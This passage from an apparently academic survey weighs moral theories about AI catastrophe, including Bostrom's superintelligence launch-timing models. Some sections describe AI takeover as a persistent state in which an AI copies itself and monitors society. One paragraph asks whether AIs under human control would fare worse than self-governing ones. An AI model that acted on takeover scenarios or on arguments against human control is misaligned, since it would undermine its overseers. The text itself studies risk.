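They doubt that any serious theory could avoid being outweighed, because its preference for the risky option would have to grow without limit as the future grew. But Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that the stakes grow in this way on views that give suffering extra weight, as well as on the total view, because a larger population can contain more suffering as well as more happiness. Rozendal concludes that the value of reducing extinction risk depends partly on how we divide our credence between these views and the total view.

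The illustrative table shows how a small change in credence can greatly change the result. When the suffering-focused score is −200, the total view adds 40 points to prevention and the suffering-focused view subtracts 40. If the future were a thousand times larger and both scores grew in proportion, these contributions would still cancel out. But moving one percentage point of credence from the rights-based view to the suffering-focused view would then reduce prevention's overall score to about −2,000. Moving it to the total view instead would raise the score to about 1,000.

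### Is this robustness or swamping?

When one kind of theory swamps the rest, the result does not show that the theories agree or that safety has broad support among them. Greaves and Ord emphasise that safety can win even if most of our theories favour the risky option. The result would survive large changes in our credence in those other theories, but it would fail if we gave no credence to the total view and its close relatives.

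Greaves and Ord consider whether swamping is a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness. They agree that the approach sometimes gives absurd results. A tiny credence that it is extremely good to set cats on fire for fun should not determine how anyone acts. They also discuss Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. If you name a large enough reward, handing over the wallet has positive expected utility, however little you believe him.

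But people also insure their homes against disasters they think are very unlikely, which seems sensible. Greaves and Ord think extinction is more like the insurance case. Philosophers take the total view seriously enough that an honest inquirer should probably give it a credence of at least 1%. Its recommendation is also not repugnant, since most people already think extinction would be very bad. Still, Greaves and Ord accept that someone could reasonably see their results as a reason to reject the rule.

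The comparison with insurance is most convincing when the sacrifice is small, such as 0.1% of lifetime wellbeing. If we use Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives instead of 70 trillion, reducing the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth 100 billion lives. Someone with a 10% credence in the total view and a 90% credence in a person-affecting view would have to recommend that all seven billion people give up everything good in their lives for that reduction. Few people who think extinction would be very bad would accept this.

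*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) describes another way large numbers can bring theories together. Many theories do not simply add up the value of each life. But if there are enough other individuals whom our choices don't affect, such as those who lived in the past, these theories come to imply the same choices as additive ones. For example, adding someone to a huge population raises the average only if her life is better than average, so the average view behaves like a critical-level view. Because the theories agree, nobody has to weigh their stakes against each other. But on the average view, survival is then an improvement only if future lives are better than the average life so far.

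### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord propose a rule under which a theory does not gain influence just because it assigns higher stakes to a choice. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what they decide. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea earlier, calling it a metaphor and admitting that it was "a bit under-determined".

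Newberry and Ord suggest telling the delegates that a lottery will decide each vote, with every option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the odds, so a majority has a reason to bargain with it. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can be told this even though the option with the most votes actually wins. That rule prevents an option with very little support from winning by luck.

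In the example, the total view would have 40 delegates, the person-affecting view 30, the suffering-focused view 20 and the rights-based view 10. With the original scores, 60 delegates prefer prevention and 30 prefer aid, so prevention wins without bargaining. If the suffering-focused score is −100 or −200, 50 delegates prefer aid and 40 prefer prevention, and the ten rights-based delegates, who prefer neither option, could trade their votes.

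Having more to lose does not give the suffering-focused delegates extra votes, but it would lead them to make larger concessions to stop the kind of prevention they fear. The total view's delegates would also make large concessions to keep some prevention. The two groups might agree to split the money, or to fund only work that also makes a surviving civilisation less likely to cause great suffering. Expected choiceworthiness rarely recommends splitting the money, because if every dollar does as much good as the one before, the best use of the first dollar is also the best use of the rest. Newberry and Ord think the parliament's openness to compromise is an advantage, since an option that is acceptable on several theories often seems better than one that is excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on another.

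The parliament has its own problems. If three theories have equal numbers of delegates, different majorities could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the choice would depend on which pair they voted on. Delegates who vote on one small decision at a time may miss trades between decisions that would be better according to every theory, but nobody can work out what they would choose if they voted on all the decisions of a lifetime at once. Newberry and Ord also concede that there is no accepted theory of how real parliaments should work for us to copy.

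### Directions instead of totals

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) take another approach, which avoids adding up the scores of different theories. They ask how the arrival of AI far more capable than humans should change the policies that people already favour. They call this a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in space. Here the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows which way someone with that position should move.

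Suppose you now give a goal, such as economic equality, an amount of emphasis X. Advanced AI creates special circumstances Y, in which you should give it emphasis f_Y(X). The function f might add the same amount to everyone's starting emphasis, or it might be more complicated. The method is useful only if the changes form a pattern. If every ideology required a different change, Bostrom and colleagues say, f would be just "a lookup table".

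They also leave out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, if advanced AI gave two countries more reason to attack each other, the general advice would be to attack more, which neither would want.

They give extra weight to avoiding destruction from advanced AI because the risk is plausibly not very small, and they would judge a policy partly by how much good safety work it would produce. They also think it becomes more important to prevent failures of international cooperation, such as a race in which developers neglect safety to finish first.

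This method compares each position only with itself, so it does not need a common scale. A libertarian and a socialist can both conclude that they should now care more about AI safety without agreeing on how much it matters compared with liberty or equality. This makes the method a good way to look for policies that people with different values could support.

But it is less useful for deciding what moral uncertainty requires. Bostrom and colleagues try to be neutral between views and private interests that are common "amongst influential actors", but an unpopular moral theory might still be true. Moral views also need not all recommend change in the same direction. Someone who thinks that human survival would make the future worse has no reason to work harder for survival just because AI has made extinction more likely.

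Even a single person may have aims that conflict. Bostrom and colleagues think that advanced AI makes safety more important, but also that its benefits should preferably arrive soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them. A delay might improve safety but deprive some of those people of their share of the benefits. They say that how much weight to give early arrival depends on one's values.

Agreement that a goal should get more priority than it does now also doesn't show how much priority it should ultimately get. A government that spends $1 on AI safety for every $1,000 it spends on health could act on this agreement by doubling its AI safety budget, and it would still spend 500 times as much on health.

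## Is an AI catastrophe bad if only people who exist, or will exist anyway, count?

The total view prevailed in Greaves and Ord's calculations because it counts the people whom extinction would prevent from living. On a person-affecting view, their absence is not a loss, because they never exist to be worse off. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) therefore describe premature extinction as "at worst neutral" in itself on such a view. That judgment leaves aside what people alive at the time would lose.

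### The asymmetry

Many people who see no reason to create happy lives still think it would be wrong to create a miserable one. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, explains its appeal in terms of complaints. If we create someone who we know will have a bad life, that person can complain about what we did, but if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

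In one of his examples, Adam stands for the present generation and has a wellbeing of 10. We can leave him as the only person, or add Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, who would have a slightly bad one. Adam's wellbeing is the same either way. If only complaints matter, we should add nobody, because Abel would have a complaint and no one else would. Any long future will include some people like Abel, so the same reasoning seems to favour extinction.

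Thomas does not find this convincing. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The happiness of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but it might justify creating all three people despite Abel's bad life. Both options would then be permissible.

Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion about which outcomes are better. If a world has one person with a wellbeing of 5, adding two people with a wellbeing of 1 each doesn't make it worse, since adding happy lives is neutral. If one of the newcomers then falls to −1 while the other rises to 5, that seems an improvement, because the gain is twice the loss. So the final world, with one happy and one miserable newcomer, can't be worse than the original. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out something bad.

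It can also cancel out something good. Suppose again that there is one person at 5, and that we could raise her to 6 while adding someone else at 1. This looks like an improvement, but it can't be one if adding a happy life is merely neutral. It would be better for the same two people to have 5 each, which is more equal and gives a higher total. That outcome only adds one happy life to the original, so it isn't better than the original, and the outcome with 6 and 1, which is worse, can't be better either. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the asymmetry but, like Frick, thinks that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, because the neutral value of all the extra lives might cancel out that value too.

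### A large population either way

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could cause a different kind of catastrophe. They consider "persistent states", which are states that the world, once in them, would be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is one. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, because the AI could copy itself indefinitely and monitor all of society.

This could happen through an AI takeover, or through entrenchment, in which an authoritarian leader uses AI to secure his rule and then passes power to an AI that shares his goals. The future could still be populated in either case. More resources would help a ruler with almost any goal, from building grand temples to doing research, so the ruler would have a reason to settle other planets and create a large workforce. The workers might be almost entirely AIs, although a dictator might also want many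 human followers. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that "there will be a large population in the future either way". AI safety work would then improve lives that were going to exist anyway, even if it didn't increase their number. People who disagree about the value of extra happy lives can still agree that it is better if a population of a given size lives well.

The argument also works for someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good. They might not want to prevent extinction, but if a civilisation will last for millions of years whatever we do, they still have reason to make it less bad.

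Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. On the lowest of their three estimates of the future population, 10¹⁴ lives, each $100 spent this way is as valuable as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on malaria nets.

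That estimate assumes the catastrophe is at least as bad as extinction would be on the total view. But for someone who holds a person-affecting view and accepts the argument, only the difference between how well the later population would live with and without the catastrophe counts. If that difference is a tenth of the value of a good life, $100 does as much good as saving 10 lives, which is still 400 times as much as spending it on the nets. If there is no difference, the money achieves nothing for the later population.

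### Different futures contain different people

The later population would be made up of different individuals in each case. Parfit pointed out that a person's identity depends on which egg and sperm meet, so small changes in timing lead to different people. Southan's *Summary*, a short account of a paper by Mogensen, explains that even crossing a street and making a stranger pause can affect who is born. An AI takeover would change far more than that. The AIs living under it would be different individuals from the humans who would have lived otherwise, not worse-off versions of them. If the AIs' lives were worth living, none of them would have been better off without the takeover.

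Person-affecting views deal in two ways with the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice changes who will exist. Thomas imagines that Adam can make a sacrifice that would replace three people who have slightly good lives with three different people who have better ones. On a narrow view, he should not make it, because he would be worse off and nobody would be better off than they could have been. On a wide view, it doesn't matter that the three people are different, so the gain in wellbeing can outweigh Adam's loss.

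Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument does not work on narrow views, which they say treat outcomes with different populations as incomparable. They set these views aside as "implausible, for precisely this reason". On a typical wide view, we match each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare the wellbeing of the two people in each pair. They say wide views tend to have the same implications as total utilitarianism for AI catastrophes.

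People often adopt a person-affecting view because they think an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone. The narrow view follows that idea most strictly, and calling the view implausible dismisses it quickly without showing what is wrong with the idea.

Narrow views can still support preventing some AI catastrophes. If the three people in Adam's case would otherwise have bad lives, they have complaints of their own, which could outweigh his. Thomas expects a great many views to support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even if this makes people alive now somewhat worse off.

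### What if the benefit is only probable?

Adam knows what his choice will lead to, but AI safety work can only change the probabilities. Thomas found that existing theories of the asymmetry had almost nothing to say about risk, so he proposed three principles for extending them:

- For each person, what matters is how likely each pair of results is, meaning what she would get under one option and under the other. It doesn't matter whether heads or tails brings it about.
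- For each way the coin might land, what matters is how many people face each pair of results, not who they are.
- Copying everyone, so that more people have the same interests at stake, doesn't change which option we should choose.

He shows that if we accept these principles, a theory's verdicts about cases without risk determine its verdicts about risky ones. He applies this to a wide view that also forbids creating happy people at a cost to those who will exist anyway. On that view, we add up the effect on people who exist under both options, the effect on later individuals up to the number both options have in common, and any bad lives among the extra individuals. If there is risk, we use expected numbers and expected wellbeing.

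Suppose ten people are alive now. A safety measure would lower each person's wellbeing by one unit and reduce the probability of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%. It would also change who is born. Without a catastrophe, 1,000 later individuals will exist, each with a wellbeing of 50. The catastrophe doesn't affect the original ten, but it leads to one of three futures: one with nobody in it, one with 1,000 AIs at a wellbeing of 5, or one with 1,000 AIs at −5.

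| View | Nobody | AIs at 5 | AIs at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +4,990 | +4,490 | +5,490 |
| Wide view | −10 | +4,490 | +5,490 |
| Narrow view with the asymmetry | −10 | −10 | +490 |

*Net value of an illustrative safety measure, by the future that the catastrophe would lead to.*

If the catastrophe leaves nobody, the measure adds 100 happy lives in expectation. These don't count on the wide view, so only the cost of 10 remains. If the catastrophe leaves AIs at 5, the number of later individuals is the same whether or not it happens. The measure is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 × (50 − 5) = 4,500, minus the cost. On the narrow view, only the misery counts, and the measure halves the expected misery from 1,000 units to 500. This assumes that a chance of happy lives can't make up for a chance of miserable ones. If it could, the last figure would also be −10.

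### What does it cost to keep the narrow view?

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, gives a better reason to doubt narrow views. He shows that anyone who thinks benefits to future people can't outweigh benefits to present people, when our choice affects who those future people will be, must also deny other principles that seem hard to reject. In this example, 1 means a great life, 0 means an okay life that is still worth living, and a dash means the person never exists. Only Ann is alive now.

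| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cara | Dev | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Better future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Hypothetical | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

*Four outcomes based on Wilkinson's examples.*

"Better future" and "rearranged" each have two great lives and one okay life. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the two outcomes are equally good. "Rearranged" has the same people as "better present", but Bob is better off and nobody is worse off, so it is better. So "better future" is also better than "better present", which narrow views deny.

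Someone with a narrow view will probably reply that it does matter who has which life. Wilkinson gives a second argument, which assumes only that two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable: either one is better or they are equally good. If "better future" isn't better than "better present", where Ann does better, then "better present" must be at least as good. By the same reasoning, "better future" is at least as good as "hypothetical" because of Dev, and "hypothetical" is at least as good as "better present" because of Bob. These rankings form a circle, so all three outcomes must be equally good.

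Now suppose that Cara has a great life in "better present" instead of an okay one. This makes that outcome better than before, and therefore better than "hypothetical". But Bob is the only person in both outcomes, and he is worse off in "better present", so on the narrow view it can't be better, which is a contradiction.

The narrow view can avoid this problem if it treats outcomes with different people as incomparable, as Greaves and MacAskill describe it. But then, implausibly, a future of great lives is no better than one in which the same number of other people have okay lives, even if bringing about the great lives requires no sacrifice from anyone.

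Wilkinson extends the argument to small probabilities. He starts with a great future that is certain, then repeatedly makes it slightly less likely but vastly better. If every step is an improvement, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic future can be better than a certain benefit to people alive now. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to say that at some point no gain could be large enough to make up for a tiny loss of probability.

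These results support the wide view's conclusion about AI takeover more than they support preventing extinction. Wilkinson extends them to better futures that also have more people by assuming that if a change improves an outcome, also adding an extremely happy person can't make the result worse than the original. But the worse outcome in these comparisons still contains many future people, so the results don't show that survival is better than an empty future.

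### Can a better future be optional?

Even if a future without an AI takeover would be better, we might not be obliged to bring it about. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen makes this objection to an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. He imagines a woman, Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers wellbeing and that Hiroko will be equally well off either way.

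Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better, but doubts that she has to. She may have a blind child instead of no child, and no child instead of a sighted one, so he asks why she may not have a blind child instead of a sighted one. He admits that this isn't a proof, because permissions don't always combine this way. You may break a lunch promise to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, and you may play video games instead of taking that risk, but you may not break the promise just to play video games. Still, he thinks such exceptions need an explanation, and he finds no good one in Hiroko's case.

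Greaves and MacAskill think that high stakes create an obligation to act, at least if acting violates nobody's rights and requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. But Hiroko's case already meets both conditions. Mogensen also imagines that she faces the same choice repeatedly. If she is permitted to conceive without waiting each time she chooses, she is also permitted to plan never to wait, even though the total loss of wellbeing grows without limit.

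His explanation again uses Gert's distinction. The happiness of future people can justify great sacrifices but can't require them, whereas the prospect of miserable lives can require them. In the illustrative case, a donor would be free to buy malaria nets instead of helping to prevent a takeover by AIs with a wellbeing of 5, although preventing the takeover would be better. But she might be required to help prevent a takeover that led to AIs with a wellbeing of −5. Mogensen expects most ways of raising average wellbeing to be optional, since people in the future will probably be richer and healthier than we are. That seems less likely for people living under a permanent dictatorship.

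### Does the later population have any wellbeing to improve?

Greaves and MacAskill count AIs as part of the future population. If AIs have no experiences or interests, a takeover that kills all humans leaves nobody whose life can go well or badly, so on the wide view it has the same value as extinction. In the example, the case for the safety measure weakens as the AIs become less likely to be sentient, and disappears if they are certainly not sentient.

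Greaves and MacAskill argue that the leading theories of mind allow for consciousness in computers, and that conscious AIs would plausibly matter at least as much as humans. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that the AIs in a takeover would be conscious. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think having preferences could be enough to matter morally, even without consciousness. The argument about entrenchment doesn't depend on whether AIs matter morally if the dictator keeps a large human population.

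People in the distant future must also count for about as much as people today. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument fails if we discount future wellbeing at even a modest rate. At 1% a year, a life in a thousand years would count for about 1/21,000 of a life now. But Floris (2026) argues that even if distant future people had a lower moral status than present people, the long-term future could still be a key moral priority, though not the most important one.

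Finally, the safety work has to make the later population better off. Preventing a takeover might leave humans ruling over a huge number of AIs. Mogensen mentions the worry that our treatment of animals bodes ill for AIs that we regard mainly as tools. If AIs would live better when they governed themselves, keeping them under human control could lower the wellbeing of the future population, and a wide view would count that against safety work. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that funding AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed, but by success they mean making AI safer, which would not necessarily improve the AIs' lives.

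## Could people alive today gain from accepting a high risk of AI catastrophe?

Even someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to prevent extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting one percentage point from the risk that they all die saves about 80 million lives in expectation. That is more than the roughly 62 million people who now die each year from all causes.

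### What would a government pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case on the benefits to people alive today, using the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They think that an argument from the huge number of possible future lives would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this.

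"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (Shulman and Thornley) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. It uses Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, they combine to about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

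Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, such as prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- If a catastrophe kills five out of nine billion people, the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
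- The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation places on saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

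These are cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. With a higher value per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

The weakest part of the calculation is the reduction in risk, which is a judgment. The ratios also cover the whole package, which is mostly about pandemics. But the AI part is cheap. On the same assumptions, spending $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 50,000, counting only the benefits to Americans already alive.

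Research and monitoring cost money but need not slow down technology. Shulman and Thornley note that very cautious regulation might also deprive living people of cures and other technologies that would extend their lives. If AI could extend lives enormously, this loss might be larger than all the other drawbacks of preventing catastrophe.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Critics of AI companies often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves dramatically.

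He takes average remaining life expectancy to be 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the annual risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy compared with never launching when

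(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The chance of success only has to exceed 40/1,400, or 1 in 35, so x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the chance of success would have to exceed two thirds, so x could be at most 33%.

Life might also become better as well as longer. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, the condition becomes

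x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after launch is twice as good, the limits rise to 98.6% for a life expectancy of 1,400 years and 66.7% for one of 60 years.

Here x is the probability that everyone dies, not the probability of an AI takeover. Bostrom points out that AI with the wrong aims might leave many people alive, so the acceptable probability of creating such AI could be even higher. But a takeover could also be worse than death. If failure gave people 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

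### How long is it worth waiting?

Never launching is not the only alternative to launching now. Safety research might reduce the risk, and Bostrom's second model looks for the best time to launch. People die at the rate m₀, or 1 in 40 each year, until launch, and at the rate m₁, or 1 in 1,400, after a success. The risk of catastrophe is p₀ today and falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r measures the speed of safety progress. Expected remaining life is

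E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the expected length of life before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. The best launch time is where the derivative of E is zero:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

In other words, we should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is 19%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include the following delays.

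| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

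*Best delay for people now alive in Bostrom's basic timing model, with the launch risk that his formula implies.*

The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and AI safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast.

The constant death rate probably biases the model against waiting. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, about three times the real number, which is lower because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, it is worth waiting at least a little when the risk is above 6% using the real current death rate, compared with 19% using the model's rate.

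### Is a very long life worth the gamble?

The basic model counts every year of life equally. Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. He first discounts future years by 3% annually, so the distant benefits of a long life count for less. He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally, he gives additional years less value the more years a person already has, using a formula from health economics in which doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by about 1.67.

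| Assumptions | 10% of risk removed each year | 1% of risk removed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | At once |
| Discounting added | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Better life added | 6.7 years | At once |
| Diminishing value added | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

*Best delay when the risk today is 50%, as Bostrom adds each assumption to the ones above it.*

With all three complications, the recommended launch still has a 48% chance of killing everyone if progress is slow and a 21% chance if it is faster.

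Even an extremely good future does not always justify an immediate launch, because once the future is good enough, the chance of reaching it matters most, and waiting can improve that chance. With a 3% discount rate and a 10% annual reduction in risk, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34%.

Someone could resist the gamble by valuing long life much less than Bostrom assumes. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a person who refuses any risk above 10% would have to think that 1,400 healthy years are worth only 11% more than 40 ordinary ones. Someone could hold that view, and Bostrom discusses the similar idea that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. He thinks this idea seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a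 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. If we put individual life expectancies into Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

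Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom therefore expects them to favour an earlier launch than people who give everyone's interests equal weight would. The old and the sick cannot wait for safer technology, and people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average, even though their populations are younger.

But the old are not obviously worse off than the young. An 80-year-old has already had more life than a ten-year-old, who might lose almost all of hers if the launch fails. Bostrom rejects the idea that this gives the child a stronger claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger because she has fewer years left. If we compare total lifespans instead, young people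 in rich countries are usually better off, because they can expect decades of further medical progress. Someone who accepts the full-cup view would give more weight to the young and would want to wait much longer before launching.

### A short pause at the end

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also considers a model with two stages. Developers first build the system, and can then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after they build it, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

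In one version, developers need five years to build the system, and safety work removes 5% of the risk in each of those years. Once the system exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

When Bostrom allows the decision-maker to speed up development too, doing so is often the best policy in his model. With an initial risk of 50%, the best policy is to skip the five years of development if possible and keep the pause of 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his assumptions, it raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but people now alive would accept the added risk to get the benefits five years earlier.

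The length of the pause should also depend on evidence. In another model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is, but can run tests that dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

If ageing could be treated without superintelligence, people alive today would lose much less by delaying superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if we knew that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, which a person would need to know to decide how long to wait.

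He says his models alone do not support any particular policy. A government moratorium might push development into military projects or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer voluntarily gives up some of its lead by pausing, since the pause ends when competitors catch up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead, so the pause might end too soon.

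### Whose preferences count?

Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and only what he calls "mundane" considerations, which exclude the moral status of digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. The restriction to existing people has drawn the most criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls it a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for developing AI quickly and then disown the conclusion if anyone objects.

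Häggström also thinks the argument misrepresents what existing people want. Bostrom's calculations cover only the length and quality of their lives, but people have other preferences, including about what happens after they die. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to impose the gamble on people who don't want it, and would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

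Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", so what it recommends is worth knowing. He agrees that people care about their children, which favours waiting, but they also care about their parents, which favours speed. He left out the wish for humanity to continue, which belongs in an analysis he has not yet done.

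Even if that wish is weak, it could make a large difference. In the basic model with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, which would lower the risk to 6%.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says we can also read the risk as the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill a random 97% of humanity and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The simple model treats this exactly like a 97% chance that everyone dies, because in both cases each person has a 3% chance of a 1,400-year life expectancy, or 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Most people would consider the first launch monstrous, yet the second seems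 worse if we care at all about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. His later models add some of what it leaves out, but they also imply that substantial risks are worth taking. A 19% risk would correspond to killing about 1.5 billion people for the benefit of the rest.

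He also thinks that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Killing at random would give everyone an equal chance of survival but lead to very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians oppose. This concern about equality explains why someone might prefer a shared risk. The distinction between killing and allowing defends a government that decides not to intervene better than it defends a company that launches the system itself.

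### What Bostrom wrote in 2003

The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his work on existential risk, but he had described the same conflict more than twenty years earlier. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe could prevent 10²⁹ potential lives, if minds can run on computers. A total utilitarian therefore seems to have a reason to hurry, but has a stronger reason to avoid extinction, which would waste everything the universe makes available. A delay would waste only a tiny part of it, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

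Person-affecting utilitarians count only people who exist or will exist anyway. On their view, if nobody now alive will benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considered this a disaster comparable to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, surviving and settling space soon both become much more important. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to "balance the risk of people dying of old age" against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

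The 2026 models quantify that balance, and the two views lead to very different delays. If lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, a one-year delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. If the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 10% of its current level, a total utilitarian would wait about 170 years, compared with 9.4 years in the basic model for people now alive.

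This comparison ignores other dangers that superintelligence might help to prevent, such as engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of deployment against such threats. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thinks that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

### Making AI safer and making it later

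Suppose a company will launch superintelligence on a fixed date, with a 20% chance of killing everyone. Research that lowers the chance to 10% saves 800 million lives in expectation. If a successful launch would give people another 1,400 years of life, the research also adds 140 years to everyone's life expectancy. Both a total utilitarian and someone who cares only about people alive today have strong reason to fund it.

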